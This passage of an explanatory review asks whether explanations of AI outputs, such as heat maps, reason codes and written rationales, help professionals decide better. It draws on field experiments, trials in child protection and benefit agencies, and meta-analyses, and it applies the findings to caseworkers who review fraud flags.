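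Crowdworkers supplied the answers that were treated as correct, and they may know the rules less well than professional moderators do, so a moderator who disagreed with them may have been right.

The labels were also better than software could have produced at the time. Calabrese and colleagues took them from human annotations, because the best published model scored only 53% on a standard measure of how well it reproduced those annotations. Even with 80% of the explanations correct, moderators who noticed the errors complained about them. The 7.4% time saving is therefore an estimate for good labels, and a system that often marked the wrong words might save less time or none.

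Nine of the moderators became significantly faster with labels, 13 did not change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all seen the labelled posts first, when they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar material. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the labels consistently, and 8% said they had used the rules consistently. Most said they had looked at the rules only when in doubt. In this experiment, the preference for labels agreed with the measured times.

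### Advice that police officers already agreed with

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) presented 124 Dutch police officers with descriptions of three situations: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. Officers who help close off the area around a crime have to guess which way the offender went. For each situation, a simulated AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to wait. Interviews with officers had shown which place would fit their professional judgement. The researchers randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason.

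For the cash machine robbery, officers expected the robbers to leave by motorway. If the system recommended the place near the motorway, the stated reason was that robbers often flee that way. If it recommended the other place, the stated reason was that waiting there would stop them from reaching the next town. Officers then chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

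| Recommendation | Trust without a reason | Trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Trust was 0.38 points higher when the recommendation fitted officers' judgement, with an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 0.62. Reasons raised trust by 0.13 points, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. In the table, reasons appear to have raised trust only when officers disagreed with the system, but this pattern could easily be chance.

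Officers followed recommendations more often when they trusted them, and each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following. Even if reasons raised trust by 0.40 points, the top of the range, this relationship would predict only about 10% higher odds. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that reasons of this sort would seldom change where an officer went.

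Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. However, officers in two of the groups they compared also differed in general trust in technology, by up to 0.6 points. The researchers doubt that the difference had much influence, and think the recommendations themselves may have caused it.

The offenders were imaginary, so neither place was right and the experiment could not measure discernment. An officer with good judgement can do well by following only the advice she agrees with, because she will ignore many of the system's mistakes. But she will also keep any mistake or prejudice she shares with the system. If she never accepts advice that differs from her own view, the system has no effect on her decisions. The same would be true of a caseworker who accepted a flag only when the reason codes named something she already found suspicious.

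A later experiment on predictive policing did measure decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and lay people. Combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions. No form of explanation helped either group judge when to trust the system.

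Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, asked 139 people with knowledge of computer security to decide, with an AI's help, whether to block internet domains that might be malicious. Participants who received explanations reported lower trust afterwards. They neither found the task more demanding nor performed better.

Lower trust would be useful if it led people to question the AI's wrong verdicts. Performance did not improve, which suggests that it did not, or that new mistakes offset any that people avoided. Roch and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that participants applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's thresholds may have created doubt. For example, a specialist who knows that many harmless sites are only a week old might trust an AI less for giving heavy weight to a domain's age. The AI could still be right to do so, because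 it considers age together with other facts.

Explanations left trust roughly unchanged among the Dutch officers, raised it among the retired officers and lowered it among the security specialists. Neither of the two experiments that measured performance found an improvement, regardless of how trust had changed.

### Written arguments for rejecting a proposal

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators screened 48 entries. One group worked without AI, a second saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

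*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), an earlier account of the experiment, divides the 228 evaluators into 72 experts and 156 community screeners. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the screeners as non-expert, although press reports have called all 228 "experienced evaluators". The results therefore come mostly from people without specialist knowledge.

Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Explanations increased this reliance but did not improve decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The evaluators took a coherent rationale as a sign that the recommendation was correct, although a language model can write one for either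 verdict.

The two versions of the results differ on how much harm the rationales did. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Both versions support the narrower conclusion that the rationales added nothing useful to the recommendations.

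According to Wright, the later version also found that explanations substantially increased the number of good entries that evaluators rejected. An entry counted as good if a panel of experts thought it should go forward. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the technology firm Okoone. Nobody yet knows which entries will succeed, so some of the rejections counted as mistakes may have been sound judgements that the panel did not share.

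Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale. If that is right, the rationales can't have made evaluators much more compliant overall, and must have mainly affected their responses to recommendations to reject, perhaps with slightly less agreement on recommendations to pass. An organisation that tracked only overall agreement would have missed this effect.

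A flag is also a negative verdict, so reason codes might have a similar effect. Okoone reports that the researchers think explanations could suit fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer its staff to be cautious. Whether caution is preferable depends on how much harm it does. A card company can often undo a wrongly blocked payment with a phone call, while a claimant whose benefit stops may be unable to pay the rent.

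### Could staff check what the explanation told them?

Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain these differences. An inspector can look at the marked spot on a board and see that a component is missing, and a moderator can read the marked words. An officer can see on the map that the motorway is nearby, but this doesn't confirm that the robbers took it. The table applies the argument to the experiments where the explanation's content is clear, including the larger of the two with fraud analysts.

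| Staff | What the explanation supplied | Could they check it on the spot? | Would the check settle the case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors | Place of a suspected defect | Yes | Usually | Far fewer mistakes |
| Content moderators | Words that broke a rule | Yes | Usually | Faster, equally accurate |
| Radiologists | Area of a suspected lesion | Yes | Sometimes | Fewer false alarms, no more lesions found |
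| Fraud analysts | Six factors behind the score | Mostly | Seldom | Slower, no better |
| Proposal screeners | Written case for the verdict | Partly | No | More good entries rejected |
| Dutch police officers | A likely escape route | Partly | No | No clear change in trust |

The answers in the fourth column match the results better than those in the third. Staff seem to benefit most when they can check the very thing they have to decide. The fraud analysts could see much of the payment data on the same screen as the factors, so they could confirm that a billing address differed from a shipping address. That did not establish fraud, since people also send gifts. Heat maps did little for the lay people who judged moles, because seeing where the classifier found signs of cancer did not tell them whether it was right.

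Like Fok and Weld's own table, this one sorts experiments whose results were already known. Several results also fit badly.

The radiologists are the clearest exception. They overruled slightly fewer of the classifier's mistakes when they had heat maps, whereas they should have overruled more if the heat maps had helped them check it. Part of the problem is that an explanation can show only what the model has found. A heat map is unlikely to mark a lesion that the classifier overlooked, and an unmarked lung may look reassuring.

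The moderators' results support the idea only for speed. The moderators could check the marked words at once, but they were no better at recognising harmless posts. They may already have been about as accurate as the task allowed, in which case an explanation could only save them time. Experienced fraud analysts might likewise work faster without becoming more accurate.

In the proposal experiment, evaluators had the entry and could have checked parts of the rationale against it. Wright quotes the researchers' conclusion that the rationales replaced "independent verification" with persuasive text. Being able to check a reason is not enough if reading it makes people feel they don't need to. Checking a rationale also takes more effort than checking a circuit board, which people can do in a second or two without deciding to. Evaluators have to reread the proposal with the rationale's claims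 in mind, which is much of the work the AI was meant to save.

Participants in the security experiment had the knowledge to judge the AI's reasons but still gained nothing. Reasons may need to match the criteria that staff use, as well as being easy to check. But this carries a risk, because people readily trust advice that matches what they already think, as the Dutch officers did.

A simpler explanation for the favourable results is that the AI was usually right. The classifier was right on 97.5% of the circuit boards and 90% of the X-rays, and the simulated one on 90% of the posts, whereas only about 15% of the fraud analysts' flags were right. Greater acceptance of the AI's outputs could by itself explain most of the radiologists' results. It can't explain the inspectors' results, because they followed more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones, and made fewer mistakes than the classifier.

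None of these experiments varied how easy the explanation was to check while keeping the task and the AI the same, so they can't separate the two accounts. A benefit agency could do so with its own closed cases. It could show some caseworkers the code "same bank account as another claim" as text alone, and show others the same code with both claims open at the account number. If the second group rejected more of the wrong flags, such as those for couples with a joint account, without rejecting more of the right ones, the improvement would be due to the evidence shown beside the code. The agency could run the same comparison for "second change of address this year", where caseworkers could confirm the fact just as quickly but still wouldn't know whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

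## Evidence from organisations that use such systems

Most of the experiments so far used closed or invented cases, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. In a working benefit office, mistakes affect real claimants, other cases pile up while the caseworker thinks, and a manager may later ask her why she overrode a flag. Over months of using the same screen, she might also learn which reasons tend to come with wrong flags, or she might stop reading the reasons.

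Organisations seldom introduce reason codes without changing something else. An agency may bring in a new model, a training course and new guidance in the same month, and any of these could change how many flags staff accept. Its records will also miss many mistakes, because nobody investigates most of the cases that staff dismiss. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) calculated from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that was not investigated. An evaluation that counted only investigated cases would have missed those earlier decisions not to investigate.

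### Stock allocators who overruled the readable algorithm

The nearest thing to a trial of readable reasoning in a working organisation is a field experiment at a fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022). The participants were the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, the New York owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

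For half of the decisions, these allocators got advice from an algorithm that took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. Anyone could follow the arithmetic. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and then 20 handbags, and the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%. The forecast is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.6

so the algorithm recommends about 16 bags. An allocator who puts last week's 20 down to a street festival might send 12. If she is right, the store avoids a surplus, and if demand has really risen, it runs out.

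For the other half, the advice came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The allocators couldn't trace how it reached its recommendations, but they accepted them more often and got better results. According to Brown, when the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

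DeStefano and colleagues looked for the cause in 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the readable algorithm's recommendation surprised them, allocators examined the calculation, made up a story about how the inputs had produced the result, and overruled it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators believed they understood a complex process better than they did. They couldn't find fault with the opaque model's calculation because they couldn't see it. Knowing that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test that model also reassured them.

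The allocators had some reason to distrust the readable algorithm, since they could see that it left out promotions and holidays. But sales suffered, so their corrections must have done more harm than good. This is underreliance, whereas the lay people who read a language model's reasons for a skin diagnosis relied on the model too much.

A caseworker could troubleshoot a reason code in the same way. If she reads "second change of address this year", she might decide that the claimant is escaping a violent partner and clear the flag without checking. The claimant could equally have moved to hide a partner's income, so the code may make her more or less likely to accept the flag, depending on which explanation comes to mind.

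The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because the two algorithms differed in more than readability. They used different data, and only the opaque one involved the allocators' colleagues. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing its higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators couldn't examine. The readable algorithm also showed allocators the whole formula, whereas a reason code names only a few factors in the calculation. A cleaner test would give everyone advice from the same model and show its working to a random half.

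### Showing managers how their overrides turned out

A high override rate doesn't show that staff are wrong. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer whose algorithm flagged underperforming products for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of its choices. To test whether the buyers had information the algorithm lacked, the researchers Kushwaha and Kesavan designed an experiment in which the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some of its stores. If other stores follow the algorithm on the same products, comparing sales shows which choice was better.

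A benefit agency can fully investigate a random sample of the flags that caseworkers clear and tell the caseworkers what it found, although it can't stop a claimant's payment in one office and continue it in another.

IESE Business School describes research on seven sales campaigns at Zara, during which managers used a decision support tool. Zara revised its dashboards to show managers the revenue their decisions had produced, in a form that was easier to interpret. This led the managers who had overridden the tool most to follow it more.

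This result need not contradict the Tapestry experiment, because the two companies showed staff different things. Zara's managers saw the results of their own decisions and followed the advice more often, while Tapestry's allocators saw how the algorithm had calculated its advice and followed it less often. Following the tool more often improves decisions only if the tool is better than the manager, but revenue figures give her some evidence of whether it is. The fraud analysts similarly said it would help to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments. A benefit screen might show that full checks had found a fault in 6 of the last 40 claims that staff cleared despite an income mismatch.

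### Call screeners who saw a score without reasons

Child protection agencies in the United States have minutes or days to decide whether to send an investigator after someone reports a child at risk. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help make this decision. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the tool reduces hundreds of pieces of administrative data to a single risk score, and county guidelines strongly encourage investigation for the highest scores.

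Kawakami and colleagues studied how screeners used the tool. According to a summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the county had told screeners very little about how the tool worked, and that screeners considered it unreliable because it behaved in ways they didn't expect. The screeners made a collaborative game of learning more about it.

People evidently look for reasons even when the screen shows none. Screeners who watch scores go up and down could easily form wrong theories about why, since Tapestry's allocators misjudged a much simpler algorithm even though they knew its formula. Accurate reason codes could correct such theories, a benefit that short experiments would miss.

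Distrust of the tool did not necessarily make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also cites research that found that decisions based on the tool's predictions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken predictions. Agreement with the tool does not necessarily show trust in it either, because a screener who investigates a child with the highest score may be following the county's guidelines.

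### A randomised trial with real referrals

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a Colorado county. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers review the latest reports and decide which families an investigator should visit. About 30% of reports lead to an investigation. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. The teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for children in one group, while the same screen showed no score for children in the other.

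The score represented the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. It came mainly from the household's past contact with child protection services, and the new allegation had no effect on it. The team heard the allegation before looking up the score. Team members knew what information the model used and what it predicted, but nobody explained why a particular child's score was high or low. Their notes show that they consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

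Hospital records showed 21% fewer injury admissions among children whose scores were available. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. The p-value is just below the usual threshold, and the researchers chose the six measures in advance but did not specify how to combine them. The hospital data are still a strength because the tool's developers had no access to them and the outcome didn't depend on the agency's own judgement of who was in danger.

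The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. The notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about facts it left out, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think teams could spend more time on the current allegation because the score summarised the family's history in one number. The benefits were concentrated in complex referrals, including those that team members had said they were unsure about.

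An evaluation that measured only agreement with the tool would have missed the improvement. Agreement wasn't clearly defined, because the score predicted foster care and the team was deciding whether to visit. A child with a long history might have a score of 19 while the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect under state law. A child with no history might have a low score while the report contains a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate. In both cases the team should depart from the score, even though it may still be a good estimate of the child's chance of entering foster care.

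The trial had the equivalent of a data-only group and a score-only group, so it can't show what reasons would have added, but it does show that professionals can benefit from a score without a reason for each case. These teams had information the model lacked, and they knew in general what the model used. An hour's training on a model's inputs may therefore provide some of the benefit that organisations expect from reason codes. The teams also discussed each case until they agreed, which could have protected them from one person's misreading of the score, whereas a caseworker who reviews flags without colleagues lacks that protection.

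Accurate reasons would have been easy to calculate because the model was a LASSO logistic regression, a type of linear model that drops factors that contribute little and gives each remaining factor a fixed weight. The designers had agreed with the county not to disclose which factors remained, though the full list of candidates was public. Reason codes would mostly have named past contact with the agency, such as "four earlier referrals". That might have saved the teams some searching, but it might also have drawn them back to the family's history when the useful change was that the teams had moved on from it.

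### What screeners asked for

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model of this kind. The teams they observed spent five to ten minutes on each case, including a minute or two of discussion before the decision. Teams used much of that time to identify risk and protective factors and weigh them against each other. For example, a very young child is more vulnerable, while a mother keeping an aggressive partner away from her children is a protective factor.

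The researchers built five displays to accompany the score. Their interviews and a user study with 13 experts suggested that feature attributions were the most useful. This preference makes sense because screeners already list facts for and against an investigation.

The same resemblance could lead to double counting if a team looks up four earlier referrals and then sees them again as the top reason for the score. Zytek and colleagues report that explanations can cause cognitive biases, and they left the effect on decisions to later work. Their results show what screeners wanted, but people do not always want what helps them, as with the participants who preferred highlighted passages when matching papers to reviewers.

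Staff may also want reasons to justify their decisions, which has little to do with accuracy. In a review of 55 papers, Zytek and colleagues identified accountability as one of the problems people have with models, and listed explanations of individual predictions among the remedies. A caseworker who stops a payment has to record why, and she can copy the reason code into the file. If she clears the flag, she has to write her own justification and may have to defend it if the claim later proves faulty. Reason codes could therefore make accepting a flag easier than overriding it, even for someone who isn't persuaded by them. An experiment can't detect this effect if participants don't have to justify their decisions. An agency could reduce the imbalance by showing common grounds for clearing a flag, such as "employer confirmed late filing", on the same screen.

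### Benefit claims

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will make every decision on the selected claims. The department says some of the model's criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system.

Researchers and campaigners want claimants to know more about why the model selected them. The article doesn't say what the reviewing officials see. If the officials see reasons, these will be hard to keep confidential, because an official who asks a claimant only about a second bank account has more or less told her why she was selected.

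An official who sees the reason a claim was selected can start in the right place, but she may close the case once she finds an innocent explanation for that one fact, and miss an error elsewhere. If the department withholds the reason, she has to go through the whole claim, which takes longer but gives the department a fairer measure of how often the model is right. The department could show officials the reasons for a random half of the selected claims, and compare the errors found and the time taken. It would need a second, independent review of a sample from each half to learn what the first officials had missed.

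Reasons for single claims would not show whether the system flags some groups disproportionately. According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. An official who reviews one disabled claimant's file may see sensible reasons for the flag, but the disproportion becomes visible only when someone counts flags across thousands of claims.

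US state agencies are under financial pressure to find errors in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, because a recent law requires states with error rates above 6% to pay up to 15% of the programme's costs. States are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications, according to the radio programme Marketplace.

Michigan, where the error rate for SNAP payments was nearly 10% last year, uses an AI tool to check payments before it issues them. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. He said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 cases, or roughly $100 a case. The article gives no figure for how many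 of these potential errors a person later confirmed. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the department for evidence that the tool works properly.

A penalty for high error rates could affect how staff respond to reasons. If managers are worried about the error rate, a plausible reason may be enough to persuade a caseworker to hold a payment. None of the experiments put participants under this sort of pressure.

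A Michigan case also shows the harm that wrong flags can do. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS automatically sent messages accusing tens of thousands of residents of wrongly claiming unemployment benefits. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the amounts demanded. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement over false fraud accusations against 3,000 people. Because the messages went out automatically, the case doesn't show how reviewers behave, but an agency can use it when deciding how heavily to weigh a wrongly accepted flag.

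### How often real flags are right

The effect of reason codes on the number of correct decisions depends on flag precision, and organisations rarely publish it. The available figures measure different things:

| Cases | Who or what selected them | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments at the online shop | Fraud model and the shop's rules | Payment is fraudulent | About 15% |
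| Child protection investigations, United States, 2018 | Mostly human screeners | Investigation finds abuse or neglect | 16.8% |
| Universal Credit reviews | DWP | Review finds a payment error | 21% |
| Colorado children with the top score of 20 | Risk model | Child enters foster care within two years | 48% |

The figure for Universal Credit is the least certain. IBTimes UK attributes it to the Administrative Fairness Lab and gives no period or sample size. The figure covers reviews in general, so it doesn't measure the precision of the model on trial, but it could serve as a rough baseline. If 35% of the model's selections contained errors, the model would find errors more efficiently than current reviews do, but 65% of the claimants it selected would still go through a review that found no error.

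Agencies received 4.3 million referrals in one year and investigated 56% of them, about 2.4 million. About 400,000 of those investigations found abuse or neglect, a share that Zytek and colleagues put at 16.8%. This figure mainly reflects human judgement, and the true share may be higher because investigations can miss abuse or neglect.

The Colorado model's estimated risk of entering foster care was 48% for a score of 20, 14% for a score of 15 and below 0.5% for a score of 1, though whether a child enters care depends partly on the agency. A score of 15 looks like three quarters of the way up the scale, but its estimated risk is less than a third of the risk at 20. The screen displayed these percentages in a corner, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. Caseworkers who see "15 out of 20" with a list of sensible reasons might reasonably suppose that such flags are usually right,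 and stating the percentage would correct that impression more directly than any reason code could.

All four figures are below 50%, the break-even precision when reasons raise acceptance of right and wrong flags equally and both errors are equally harmful. In child protection the harms are far from equal, since a needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress and damage a parent's job prospects, while a missed case can end in a child's death. If an agency considers a missed case ten times as bad as a needless investigation, break-even falls to about 9%, and reasons that made screeners more willing to investigate could do good even at a precision of 16.8%. For a benefit agency that stops payments as soon as a caseworker accepts a flag, the same precision would be a strong argument against anything that raises acceptance of right and wrong flags alike.

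## What the pooled studies show

People who see an explanation with an AI's output make only slightly more accurate decisions, on average, than people who see the output alone. Haag (2026) found this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combined 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit or harm, a problem that pooling thousands of participants largely solves. But the average measures only whether decisions were correct, and it leaves out both experiments with fraud analysts.

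### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate experiments. Because tasks differ in difficulty, researchers first convert each result to a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary within a group.

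In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), for example, Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict a person's income bracket from census data. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, report that participants who saw the AI's prediction were right 70.0% of the time, and those who also saw a rule explaining it were right 73.0% of the time. The standard deviation was 10.6 points, so the standardised difference is

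(73.0 − 70.0) / 10.6 = 0.28

In the paper's other task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, accuracy was 63.9% without the rules and 60.0% with them. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of 7.0 gives an effect size of −0.55. By convention, researchers call an effect of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The meta-analysis then averages these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Haag assumed that the true effect of explanations varies by setting, so the result is an average of different effects.

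A drawback of this scale is that the standard deviation depends partly on how many cases each person judges. If everyone has a 70% chance of judging each case correctly, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 points over 20 cases and about 4.6 over 100. The same 2-point improvement would be 0.20 standard deviations in the shorter experiment and 0.44 in the longer one.

### Most of the gain comes from the AI's output

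People who had the AI's output and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), based on about 4,600 participants. This shows that the output and explanation help when given together, but most of the benefit could come from the output. People who had both did better than people who saw the output alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), based on about 7,700 participants.

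If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52 or 53 times in 100. The figure would be 50 if explanations had no effect, and it is 64 for the package compared with no help.

If the standard deviation of caseworkers' accuracy at the benefit agency is 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 points, or about seven more correct decisions on the agency's 800 flags. The interval runs from one to 13 more correct decisions.

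The small average doesn't depend on any one study. When Haag left out each study in turn, the average stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. Haag also found no statistical sign that researchers had tended to publish only favourable results.

### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag used a standard tool for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its methods could have distorted its result. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Some studies did not report how they had assigned participants to groups, and some excluded participants after assigning them.

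Such exclusions can create a false benefit. Suppose researchers drop everyone who fails an attention check, and careless participants fail it more often when they have a long explanation to read. The group with explanations then loses more of its careless members, so its average rises even if the explanations helped nobody.

The table gives the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's output.

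| Results included | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar past cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The gain was 0.11 in the studies that raised some concerns, so it grew steadily with the risk of bias. The differences between the three levels were statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the four high-risk studies, the average gain drops to 0.07 and is no longer clearly different from zero.

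The figure of 0.28 is based on only four studies, and the pattern didn't hold in the comparison with no help, where the gain was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), though this difference could be due to chance. Haag's standard for low risk was also fairly lenient, since a study could qualify without publishing its analysis plan in advance.

The interval for the low-risk studies extends to 0.14, so explanations may have some effect. But even that upper limit is below what researchers usually call a small effect. An organisation that expects reason codes to raise accuracy substantially therefore needs evidence that its own case is unusual.

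### Types of explanation and types of data

Feature attributions, the basis of most reason codes, were the only type with an interval entirely above zero. But the three types did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), and the intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals also include a gain of 0.11, so the result doesn't show that attributions work better. Haag also counted rules like those in the census experiment as counterfactuals, although such a rule lists facts that are enough to keep the output the same.

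Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. A counterfactual might help someone explore what would change an outcome but distract them when they have to make a quick yes-or-no judgement. This would fit the results for factory inspectors, whose heat maps marked what they had to judge. The meta-analysis did not measure how well explanations fitted tasks, so it can't confirm the idea.

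The kind of data may matter too. Schemmer and colleagues found that when people judged text such as beer reviews, those given AI advice with explanations did better than those with no help, by 0.72 (0.50 to 0.93). When people judged rows of facts in a table, the gain was 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26). A benefit file is more like the table, so the result is discouraging for reason codes.

However, seven of the eight comparisons using tables were about whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. Those outcomes are hard to predict from any format, and unaided participants were right only 60% to 64% of the time, so the poor result may be due to the subject matter rather than the tables. Because the comparisons were with unaided participants, they also can't show whether the explanation or the prediction itself was unhelpful.

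### What the averages leave out

Haag excluded experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, and so did Schemmer and colleagues, because practice in one condition can affect results in the next. This is a reasonable precaution. In the fraud experiments, for instance, the analysts always worked with the score alone before they saw explanations.

But the rule removes much of the evidence on professionals. Fraud analysts and sonographers are hard to recruit, so researchers often have each of them work under every condition. The rule excludes both fraud experiments. It would also exclude the studies of content moderators and sonographers, and the study that found dermatologists became more accurate. The pooled average is therefore a better guide to how explanations affect newcomers to a task than to how they affect experienced staff.

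Haag's result covers accuracy but not decision time, confidence or learning over months. Both the moderators' time saving and the fraud analysts' delay would have counted as no effect.

Accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Suppose 70% of an agency's flags are right, and reason codes raise acceptance of right flags by 6 percentage points and of wrong ones by 14. Out of 100 flags, staff accept 4.2 more right ones and 4.2 more wrong ones. The share of correct decisions doesn't change, so the standardised difference is zero, even though discernment has fallen by 8 points.

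Schemmer and colleagues describe individual experiments with effects that an average can hide. Carton and colleagues asked people to identify abusive online comments, with or without highlighted words. Accuracy was about 52% either way, but people with highlights tended to miss more abusive comments and wrongly mark fewer harmless ones. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people choosing insulin doses followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, whether or not it was right. The same experiment produced the largest gain in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison, 1.36, from a group of 15 people.

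In a more encouraging pooled study, Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. Participants who were shown similar meals as an explanation were better at spotting the AI's mistakes, but they preferred and trusted explanations in the form of rules.

The small positive average could come from people catching more errors, or from people accepting more advice from an AI that was usually right. Haag couldn't test whether the effect of explanations varied with the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported suitable measures or the studies were too alike. Without that test, nobody can calculate a break-even precision from the pooled results.

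### How the earlier reviews compare

Schemmer and colleagues had reached almost the same estimate in 2022 from only nine articles. Adding explanations improved on the AI's output alone by 0.07, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect was real. Haag's larger pool gave a narrower interval and a similar average. The two reviews share several articles, so they aren't fully independent.

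The pooled analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted the AI's stated confidence as an explanation, while Haag allowed it in the comparison group. For a caseworker who already sees a score of 0.60, Haag's approach is closer to the real choice of whether to add reasons to the score.

The earlier review better shows how much effects vary between settings. It puts the plausible range for the true effect in a new experiment at −0.59 to 0.74. At the lower end, a person with explanations would beat one without them about 34 times in 100, and at the upper end about 70 times. An agency that relied on the average could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the effect on its own staff.

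Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked a broader question. They collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Explanations made little difference to either result:

| Combination compared with | With explanations | Without explanations |
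|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

These figures are weaker evidence on explanations than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations may have used different tasks, participants and AI systems from those without. Haag compared groups within the same experiment. Still, the two analyses used quite different methods, and both found that explanations have little effect on average accuracy.

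Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an agency might gain more from improving caseworkers' knowledge of claims than from explaining the classifier to them.

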